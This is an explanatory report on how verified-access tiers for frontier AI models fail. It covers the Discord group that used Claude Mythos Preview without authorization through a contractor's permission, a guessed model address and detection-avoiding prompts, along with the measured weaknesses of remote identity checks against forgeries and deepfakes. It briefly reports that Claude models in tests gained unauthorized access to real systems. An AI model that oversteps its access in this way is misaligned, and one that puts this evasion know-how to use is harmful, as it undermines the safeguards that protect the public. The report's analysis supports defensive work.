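# How Verified-Access Tiers for AI Models Break Down in Practice

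## What is a verified-access tier, and what is it meant to guarantee?

A verified-access tier is a level of access to an AI model that a company gives only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The tier lets them use a model that the public cannot use, or get help that the public version of a model refuses to give. Anyone who passes the check is called a vetted holder. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run several such tiers, mostly for cybersecurity and less often for the life sciences.

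Companies offer verified-access tiers because the same knowledge serves defenders and attackers. To repair a flaw in software (a vulnerability), a defender must first find it, and often has to show that it matters by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software misbehave. An intruder needs the same flaw and much the same code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public, had by then found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

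Biology poses the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among its dual-use subjects, meaning that an answer could be used for medicine or for a weapon. Fable 5, then Anthropic's public model, passed such requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that this made Fable 5 unfit for professional drug development.

A verified-access tier judges the requester, while a filter mostly has only the request to go on. A request for an exploit can read the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from a gang that plans to extort the hospital, which limits how much a better filter can help. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos.

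The resulting exemption can be very wide. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one exploit. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model reserved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. These rates reflect willingness more than skill. On one hard exploit-writing test, run at its standard length, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

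The public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and differ only in their safeguards. Much of what these tiers protect is therefore a permission attached to an account, which anyone who controls the account can use.

### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak Access, began as Trusted Access for Cyber and has had two levels since August 2026. Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis and code review, and both individuals and organisations can request it. Red adds access to the specialised cyber models. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it by exception. Only Red relaxes the standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber, the latest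 specialised model, requires its own additional approval.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen itself. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Outsiders still gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It also ran a scheme that any security professional could apply to, and on 6 October 2026 it rebuilt that scheme into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Glasswing members move to the top tier.

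| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking of fixes | No published limit |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, vulnerability research | No published limit |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
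| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit and attack-tool development | 75 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher on a paid plan can apply to use the successor to a model that only about fifty organisations could use in April. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. The safeguards still differ by tier, and every tier bans some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

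The life-science tiers are newer and less fully documented. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos for professional research and leaves all the others in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI offers vetted organisations its general models for biological work under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Its dedicated model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further scheme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

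By default, OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber tiers cover only the access holder's internal work, but both companies approve exceptions. OpenAI's partner scheme, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, lets security vendors build the cyber models into products and services they sell. Anthropic approves some customer services case by case. In these cases, the AI company has not checked the end users, and the vendor is responsible for them.

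### One application, from passport to output

Suppose a security company with a dozen staff applies to OpenAI for Daybreak. An employee authorized to sign for the company fills in a form about the business and the work it plans to do. OpenAI then asks that employee for a government-issued ID and basic facts about the company.

This identity check is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which AI companies have borrowed from banking and which usually combines an identity document with a face scan. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, the company may ask for a live selfie, rejects photocopies, screenshots and driving licences stored on a phone, and has an outside firm, Persona, collect and hold the images. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares Anthropic's programmes with the full banking routine,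 in which the bank also works out what a customer's normal activity looks like and watches risky customers more closely.

OpenAI then decides whether to grant access based on the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to improve security more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Anthropic publishes more detailed rules on evidence. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access and has no industry accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. This evidence helps establish whether the firm does real security work, but is much less useful for establishing who will later use the model.

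The AI company approves an organisation, and an owner of the organisation's account then turns on the exemption for particular staff or software projects. At Anthropic, an administrator can add people later without a new application. For the two higher tiers, the people added must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks. On Anthropic's Team plans for small groups, which can hold only Defense Access, every user gets the exemption automatically. The published steps for adding a colleague don't include a passport or selfie check, so the AI company relies on the employer to vouch for most of the people who use its exemption.

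Each of those people, and each piece of software they run, now needs a credential, which is whatever a system accepts as proof of who is asking. Examples include a password and a passkey, which is a cryptographic key held on a device and used in place of a password. After a user logs in, the server issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. The system often treats anyone who copies the token as that user. Software generally uses an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a model on the key owner's account. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the API key as a static secret that the program sends with its requests as a "bearer token", which is a credential that works for whoever holds it.

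Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a shorter-lived credential. A program receives a token that expires within minutes, so a thief has little time to use it. But the token still belongs to a "service account", which is an identity for software in the organisation, and does not identify a person.

When an engineer at the company sends a request, the exemption applies only if several details are correct. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the request must come from the approved organisation and a project with Daybreak enabled, use a key from that project, give the exact model name, and include a setting that specifies Blue or Red. Requests for GPT-6 Cyber must also come from an internet address on an approved list. Because these checks cover only the request and the account, they can't distinguish at this point between the engineer, a contractor who has borrowed the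 engineer's laptop and a thief working through it.

The companies continue to monitor users' conduct after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations, and OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users. This monitoring can reveal that someone else is using an account only if that person behaves differently from the approved holder. OpenAI also requires some people to repeat the identity check. An individual whose account drops below the required security settings can lose approval and has to verify again, and OpenAI has withdrawn Blue access from a number of individual accounts because of a technical fault in its own verification process. Unless something lapses or goes wrong, a person proves their identity once, and after that the system checks only the credential.

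The last step is the output, which may be an explanation, a list of flaws or a working exploit. It arrives as text or a file on the engineer's machine, and nobody needs a credential to open, copy or forward it.

### Five places where the link can break

A tier is meant to guarantee that help exempted from the usual restrictions goes to the person or organisation the company checked, for the purpose it approved. That guarantee can fail in five ways between the identity check and the model's output.

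1. False identity. The applicant is not the person in the documents, or a real person or firm (a front) passes the check on behalf of someone who would fail it. Every later control then works perfectly for the wrong customer.
2. Stolen credential. An outsider copies an API key or session token, or takes over a holder's account. The holder is honest and may not know.
3. Shared or resold access. The holder lets others use the account, as a favour or for money. Here the one party best placed to notice has a reason to keep quiet.
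4. Disloyal insider. An employee whom the organisation properly authorised uses the exemption for private ends. Identity and credential are both genuine, and only the purpose is false.
5. Output passed on. No stranger ever touches the account, but the exploit or the findings reach someone who could not have obtained them directly.

Anthropic takes some of this into account when it decides who gets access. An earlier October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk of diversion as a ground for refusal. Diversion is the movement of a restricted good from a lawful holder to someone not entitled to it. Under that version, Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to give up its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities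 on or repurpose them. A passport check does not protect against compulsion, which is probably best understood as sharing under duress.

### What a participant promises

The companies rely on contracts where technical controls cannot distinguish one user from another. OpenAI's participant terms for Trusted Access for Cyber allow a customer to give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. The customer may not share its credentials with third parties, or share or sell the capabilities behind them, without OpenAI's express written consent. It is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including use of the programme by its own staff for an unapproved purpose.

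The penalties are mostly financial. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must also indemnify OpenAI by covering what it has to pay to a third party, including legal fees. The liability limits in OpenAI's ordinary service agreement do not apply here. Government bodies that cannot lawfully sign such a clause are exempt.

OpenAI's biology terms ask the applicant to warrant that it has channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person in charge of insider threats, and they set a 24-hour deadline for reporting suspected misuse. The cyber terms contain no such list. Both sets of terms depend on the customer noticing misuse and being willing to report it, and a front company or reseller will sign them as readily as any other customer.

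The cyber terms barely cover outputs. They forbid helping sanctioned entities and known malicious actors, so a tester who knowingly gives an exploit to a criminal gang is in breach. But a tester who leaves one on a shared drive, or emails it to a client who forwards it, has not shared a credential or sold access. A finished exploit could arguably count as one of the "capabilities" that the customer may not share, though the clause reads more naturally as a ban on letting others use the model. The terms do not specify who may receive an output or how long a customer may keep it, and the duty to report misuse of the programme does not mention leaked outputs.

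Some of that silence is hard to avoid, because defensive work consists largely of telling other people about flaws. The terms expressly permit responsible disclosure, and OpenAI itself used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, then reported them to Google. Anthropic has a restriction that OpenAI's terms lack. An approved holder that runs a security service may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. The rule doesn't cover what clients then do with that work.

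In the introduction to its application form, OpenAI says that it does not expect the measures to prevent all possible misuse, but that together with its other safeguards they reduce the risk significantly. The introduction gives no figure for the reduction.

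## How did outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to one participant, a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord were using the model that same day. The public learned of it two weeks later, on 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters relied on documents they had viewed and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

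The people in the channel look for information about unreleased AI models. According to the passages of Bloomberg's report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, they use bots to search for details that Anthropic and other developers have left on unsecured websites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They had good reason to look for Mythos, because Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after a security lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

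On the Tuesday that Bloomberg published its report, Anthropic said it was investigating. The same day, Mozilla announced that it had used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which gives some idea of the capabilities the outsiders had access to. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. If the participant gave the right starting date, the group had used the model for at least two weeks.

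### A contractor's permission and a pattern of names

The group combined one member's existing permission with a guess about where to find the model. The person who spoke to Bloomberg had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. Through that company, this person had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software, according to the passages on Slashdot. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. Such permission is unsurprising, because a firm that tests models for a developer may need to see them before customers do.

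The group guessed the server address that software uses to reach Mythos, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A data breach at another company, Mercor, had exposed that format. If this account is right, the Mythos address was still similar enough to the earlier ones to be guessed on 7 April.

Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it, because a server can check on each request whether the account has permission to use that model. So either the contractor's permission already covered Mythos, and the guess only helped the group find it, or the permission reached further than anyone at Anthropic intended. One commenter on Slashdot took the second view and guessed that Anthropic had tied Mythos to a general preview group instead of giving it a separate permission, but Anthropic has not publicly described how it set up the permissions. The Next Web's *Unauthorized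 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* draws a similar lesson about the risk of relying on vendor environments, rather than technical controls, to restrict access.

It is also unclear how the other members got in. They may have used the contractor's login, or the contractor may have run the model for them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the contractor opened the model to "colleagues", while Bloomberg describes members of an online forum, who may not have worked together. The security specialists quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) treat the case as an ordinary vendor failure involving shared credentials. They may well be right, but Bloomberg's account does not confirm it.

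### What the Mercor breach contributed

Mercor recruits people to produce training data and feedback for AI developers, so it holds information about its recruits and the companies it serves. Tom's Hardware traces the theft of Mercor's data through a chain of suppliers. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models from many companies. A different group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including candidates' profiles and personal information. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

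Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, also links the attack to allegedly fake security certifications that LiteLLM had obtained from a supplier, Delve. A false certificate might explain why customers trusted a tool they should have examined, but not how the attackers got in.

In Bloomberg's account, the Mercor data gave the Discord group a pattern of names, and the contractor's permission let them use the model. Tom's Hardware goes further than this evidence allows when it concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". The Discord group isn't said to have taken part in the theft, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the leaked knowledge to another group. Still, the case shows that a theft can weaken a restriction without exposing passwords. Mercor's customers could replace any keys the thieves had copied, but few people would think to keep secret how a company names its models.

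### What Anthropic confirmed, and what rests on the group's word

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through an outside vendor's environment, which is not quite an admission that anyone got in. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* says only that Anthropic confirmed it had received a report. The company also said it had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems, but this is weak reassurance because the investigation had only just begun. According to The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System*, Anthropic had not confirmed how broad the access was, how long it lasted, or whether the users found any vulnerabilities.

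Bloomberg's reporters saw more than Anthropic admitted. A member of the group sent them screenshots and gave them a live demonstration, according to Gizmodo. A live demonstration is much harder to fake than screenshots, so it is reasonable to believe that at least one unapproved person could use Mythos in April.

A demonstration cannot establish when the access began, though. The claim that outsiders had access on launch day comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source. Dated screenshots could support it, but the published accounts do not mention dates on the screenshots. The date is plausible, since the group was watching for new models and had prepared, but it is not independently established. The source also claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", which has no published support either. If that is true, the fault was in the vendor's access generally and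 had little to do with how Anthropic launched Mythos.

The group's account of its own conduct needs the most caution. The source told Bloomberg that the members wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and that they had run no cybersecurity prompts, sticking instead to tasks such as building simple websites. But according to the passages on Slashdot, they did so "in an attempt to avoid detection by Anthropic". People with harmful intentions would have the same reason to avoid suspicious requests, so the group's restraint, even if real, is poor evidence of goodwill. It also suggests that the members expected Anthropic to watch for dangerous requests more closely than for unfamiliar users.

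Later coverage sometimes omitted the source of this claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites Bloomberg for the statement that the group "has not been using the model for cyberattacks", but does not mention that Bloomberg got it from a member of the group. Records of the requests, if Anthropic or the vendor kept them, would settle most of the disputed points: the date of first access, the number of users, the models involved and the prompts. Neither company appears to have released any.

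### Which of the five failures occurred

The outsiders did not have to defeat an identity check. The published accounts describe no forged documents, front organizations or impostors posing as Glasswing partners, and the contractor seems to have been genuine and doing real evaluation work. The accounts don't describe a stolen credential either. The data theft they mention exposed a pattern of names.

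The case combines a disloyal insider with shared access. The contractor had legitimate access for evaluation and used it for private amusement. Other people then used the model too, or at least directed its use. None of the accounts mentions payment, so this was sharing, not resale. The only outputs the group has described are harmless websites. There is no sign that it passed on an exploit or a list of flaws, but the evidence for this is again largely the group's own word.

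Who the contractor worked for matters more than the label. The checks on a verified-access tier apply to customers, and this person came in through a supplier. A company that restricts a model to about fifty customers must still let its own staff work on it, and often the staff of outside testing firms too. These people have access in practice, though they appear on no list of partners. Even a perfect check on every Glasswing member would not have changed the contractor's access.

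### Was a leak inevitable?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen." Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but some were among the largest in the world, and Lindner reckoned that thousands of their people probably had access. Each addition to the group made it more likely that somebody unsuitable would get the model. The specialists quoted by IANS also thought a leak was probably inevitable, though the speed of this one alarmed them.

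As a general argument this is hard to fault. Even if each holder is very unlikely to leak, the risks add up across thousands of them. (Anthropic's own count of the first recipients was nearer fifty organisations, which only helps Lindner's case.)

The large number of people with access explains the April incident less well. No one has reported that the contractor was among the thousands of employees at partner companies. A large pool also makes a leak more likely over weeks and months, but this group claims to have got in within hours. Preparation explains that speed better, since the contractor already had a permission, the group already had the naming pattern, and they learned from the launch that there was something to find. A shorter list of partners would probably not have stopped them, but a narrower permission for the contractor might have. That agrees with Lindner's advice that companies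 should further limit who can reach their most vital systems.

Lindner went further, saying that if "some random Discord online forum" could get the model, "it's already been breached by China". The reasoning is that a state with professional intelligence services can surely do whatever a group of hobbyists can.

That is not persuasive because, in Bloomberg's account, the hobbyists relied crucially on the contractor's permission, which skill at breaking into computers does not supply. A state could recruit its own contractor or find another way in, so the incident shows that a determined government might have had an opening, but it provides no evidence that China used one. None of the reports describes a Chinese user in the vendor's environment or connects the Discord group with any government.

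Anthropic's failure to find wider access doesn't refute Lindner's claim either. The Discord group says it avoided notice by making only dull requests, and a spy could do the same and, unlike the group, not show journalists. That claim is still a guess about what China is able and willing to do. Lindner was also unsure how much of the danger attributed to Mythos was real and how much was marketing.

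US officials later became concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company that had access, according to a page from the office of US Representative Liccardo. But Anthropic had granted that access itself, so the case is not evidence of who else got in through the vendor.

### What happened afterwards

Little public information about the incident dates from after April. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published its investigation's findings, the date the group lost access, or what it or the vendor changed. The group probably lost access soon after Bloomberg's enquiries alerted Anthropic to the problem, since the company knew which vendor environment to examine, but this is an inference. The early articles from Fortune, Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware mention no criminal charges, though charges could have come later.

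Two later events were probably not consequences of the outsiders' access, though they look like it. The first was Anthropic's extension of Glasswing in June, when each new member had to meet its security requirements, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Requirements for partners would not by themselves change what a supplier's contractor can reach. The second was the US government's order on 12 June that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from the successor model, Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

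Anthropic announced security changes at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it presented them as a response to other incidents. In three of these, Claude models running without cyber safeguards for a test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. The weak point was again at an outside company that Anthropic relied on for its own work, as it had been when outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April.

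## Can forged documents and deepfakes get an impostor approved?

The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April needed no false identity, because one of them already had a contractor's permission. Someone without such permission could apply for a tier under another name. Independent tests suggest that many commercial identity-checking systems would accept a worrying share of forgeries. These tests measured how well the technology works, but none covered it as an AI company uses it, so they don't show how often OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks fail.

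Remote identity proofing means verifying online that an applicant is a particular real person. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable lines. A face matcher then compares the portrait on the document with a selfie. A liveness check looks for signs that the selfie shows a living person in front of the camera rather than a photograph or mask. The company may also look up the name, date of birth and document number in official or commercial records.

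*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025) sets out the rules for identity checks from NIST, the US standards agency. The numerical limits, in NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, are looser than an outsider might expect. A document check may accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. A face matcher may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and a liveness check must stop more than 93% of impostors' attempts to fool it.

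Multiplying the 10% and 7% chances to get 0.7% would understate an impostor's odds, because attackers can choose which test to face. Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged passport will match the portrait and pass the liveness check without a deepfake, so only the document check and the record lookup can stop them. If they use a stolen genuine passport, the document is real and its details match the records, so it is mainly the face checks that can stop them. A front can pass all of these checks because they apply with their own face and genuine documents.

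### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed in behind it

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a fake into the system. In a presentation attack, the impostor holds a fake up to a working camera, such as a printed card or a picture on a screen. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds false images into the data stream where the software expects the camera's output, so no camera needs to have captured the document or face.

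A check that catches presentation attacks may miss injection attacks, and vice versa. Photographing a screen tends to produce ripple patterns, printers leave dots, and paper and plastic have their own textures. Software can look for these traces in a presentation attack, but an injected image need not contain any. For injection, NIST therefore requires the checking company to look for signs that the pictures did not come from a genuine camera, examine the files for manipulation, and accept them only over a protected connection. In a live video interview, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. NIST acknowledges that all remote proofing is "in some way vulnerable" to these attacks.

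A deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person, can be used in either way but is particularly well suited to injection. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions. In the simpler one, prepared pictures or video of the victim replace the camera's output. In the other, a real camera films the impostor while software swaps in the victim's face in real time, so the impostor can respond to a request to blink or turn the head. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) assumes that the attacker has obtained the victim's document. The attacker then also has the portrait that the system will compare with the selfie, and can use it to make the fake.

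### What government tests found

The most relevant tests come from the US Department of Homeland Security, which ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally from July 2025 to January 2026. Document checks did worst. Seven systems examined genuine IDs and fraudulent ones obtained through the department's investigators, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and one of the two that met it still accepted nearly 5.7% of them. Another system accepted more than 10% of the fakes but fewer than 3% of the genuine documents.

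Accounts of the sample differ. Biometric Update mentions genuine IDs from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Microblink also claims that nearly half the systems did no better than chance, but this should be treated with caution because the company sells document checks and says it did well in the trials. The trials kept systems anonymous unless their vendors chose to identify themselves, so they provide no error rate for Persona, which Anthropic uses.

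The department had tested twelve document systems in an earlier round, but it withheld the figures to avoid helping fraudsters. Arun Vemury of Homeland Security said only that the error rates "were quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. That round led to the recommendation that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%, which NIST then adopted, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The NIST limit seems to be based more on what the better products could achieve than on a judgement of what is safe.

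Face matching worked much better. Ten of sixteen systems met every minimum standard when they compared selfies with the portraits on IDs, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But impostors who were demographically similar to the victim raised the median system's error rate elevenfold, and only seven systems kept that rate acceptably low. The test with similar impostors is more realistic, because an attacker with several stolen documents would pick the one showing the person most like them.

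A morph is a portrait that blends two people's faces. If an authority prints one on a genuine passport, both people may be able to use the passport. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that even the most accurate face matchers remain highly susceptible to morphs, although their ordinary error rates have fallen markedly over seven years.

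The liveness results varied widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only one of the twelve passive systems, which analyse the selfie without asking the user to do anything, met the standard for catching fakes, and it missed 1.7% of them. Three of the six active systems, which require the user to respond in some way, met the standard, and one of these missed none.

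*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), an older but larger NIST study of passive liveness checks, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. With each algorithm set to wrongly flag 1% of the genuine images, the best ones caught every ordinary printed photograph and tablet display. But even the best algorithm missed 13% of attacks using one type of impersonation that NIST chose not to describe. Combining the scores of four algorithms beat the best single one in every impersonation category, which suggests that a company could do better by using more than one product.

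Ngan and colleagues worked from stored images and excluded injection attacks. Published results on injection attacks are much scarcer. A testing laboratory tried 48 of them on a product from the face-checking company FaceTec and none succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*. FaceTec announced the result itself, and the sample is small enough that, even if all 48 attacks were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

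### Documents and faces made with AI

Das and colleagues also tested nine publicly available models on forgeries made with AI. They made 140 fake ID cards by changing the text and portraits on published layouts, printed the cards on plastic, and photographed them with four devices. At their normal settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes as genuine. When the researchers tightened the settings until only 1% of the fakes passed, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, which is too many for a company's sign-up page.

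The nine models were research systems and general-purpose AI models, not the commercial products that banks buy, and some, such as GPT-5, are no longer current. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about any particular identity-checking firm. It is better evidence that detectors trained on one set of forgeries perform poorly on another. NIST's *GenAI* project similarly reports that the performance of deepfake detectors falls by 45–50% between academic tests and real use.

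Vinogradov (2026) argues in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that people may overestimate the danger. Vinogradov generated document images with several public models and inspected them as a forensic examiner would. The images captured a document's general look but not the textures of real printing methods, materials and security features. This is probably right, but a remote check relies only on a phone's picture, so a card that would fail under a magnifier might still pass. The study was also qualitative and did not measure a pass rate, so it does not contradict the results of Das and colleagues.

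Some flaws in AI forgeries are visible in an ordinary picture. In 200 attempts at editing text fields, Das and colleagues got correct characters in 98% of English fields, but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. Incorrect characters therefore give a checker an extra clue for documents in some scripts, at least until image models improve.

*Seeing is Living?* (2022), one of the better-known studies of deepfaked faces, tested several deepfake methods on commercial liveness services and found that the success rate could exceed 40%. On one service, a deepfake method fooled the liveness check almost every time, but a separate deepfake detector stopped all of those attempts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed a great deal since then, so the 40% figure is mainly of historical interest, but a separate detector is probably still useful.

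Companies that sell identity checks publish many alarming figures, but these are weak evidence. A growing number of blocked deepfakes can mean more attacks, more customers or a better detector, and it excludes the deepfakes that got through. Surveys are weak evidence too. Das and colleagues cite one by Forrester and Experian, a credit-data company that sells identity checks, in which 69% of organisations thought their own checks inadequate against AI-made documents, but this measures their worry rather than actual fraud.

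### Cases from banks and exchanges

The best-known supplier of such forgeries was OnlyFake, an underground website that sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them, according to Das and colleagues. Vinogradov relays claims from media reports and online discussions that customers used the pictures to pass checks at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the payment companies Revolut and PayPal. The guilty plea is good evidence that the forgeries were sold, but the evidence that they worked is much weaker, and nobody has published how many attempts failed.

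OnlyFake advertised that it used "neural networks", but Vinogradov suspects it relied mostly on templates of real documents and ordinary image editing, with AI perhaps adding portraits and signatures. If so, the business didn't depend on better image models, and restricting them wouldn't end it.

Das and colleagues report that FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau) and the FBI issued alerts in 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents for bank, cheque and loan fraud. The alerts are stronger evidence that such fraud occurs than a vendor's press release would be, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Das and colleagues also mention a reported case from 2025 in which Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used AI to forge South Korean military ID cards. The cards were bait in emails to people working in defence, so they had to fool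 the recipients rather than pass an identity check.

### What fifty attempts can do

A low error rate protects a company only if the attacker can't keep trying. If each forgery has a probability *p* of passing and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2% and *n* is 50, that chance is about 64%.

| Chance that one forgery passes | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
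|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 5.7% (a system that met the Homeland Security standard) | 16% | 44% | 95% |
| 10% (the most that NIST allows) | 27% | 65% | over 99% |

The attempts may not be independent in practice. If every forgery from one supplier has the same flaw, all fifty may fail, and sending the same picture fifty times is barely more useful than sending it once. But an attacker who learns why an attempt failed can do better next time. NIST limits one way of learning this by requiring companies to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details matched the records.

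A cap on retries helps only if the company can recognise a retry. Three attempts per name is a weak limit for someone with fifty false names, so the company has to count by something harder to change than a name. NIST recommends identifying the device and watching for unusual bursts of applications. It also permits the company to search for each new applicant's face among those of earlier applicants, provided that no more than one search in 1,000 produces a false match and a person reviews any match before the company refuses someone.

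The face search is a particular problem for an attacker who puts their own photograph on each forged passport, because the same face then appears under several names. The attacker could use a different deepfaked face each time, but would then also have to get past the liveness and injection checks.

Recognition doesn't have to be very reliable to make a large difference. Suppose that after each failure the company has a probability *d* of recognising the attacker and barring them for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever getting through is then *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). With *p* at 2%, a 20% chance of recognition lowers this to about 9%, and a 50% chance to about 4%. But an attacker barred by OpenAI can still apply to Anthropic, unless the two companies share information about failed applicants.

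### Fronts and accounts that have already passed

Even a perfect document check would approve a front. The passport is genuine, the face matches, the person is alive and the records agree. The only false part is the implied claim that this person will be the one using the account, which the check doesn't test.

Some fronts don't know they are being used. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of someone who hands over identity evidence to an attacker posing as a potential employer. Its remedies include sending a notice to the person's confirmed address and training staff to recognise coercion or distress. These could well help a victim, but a willing accomplice will ignore the notice. A front can also be a company, and researchers have tested how easily shell companies get past checks.

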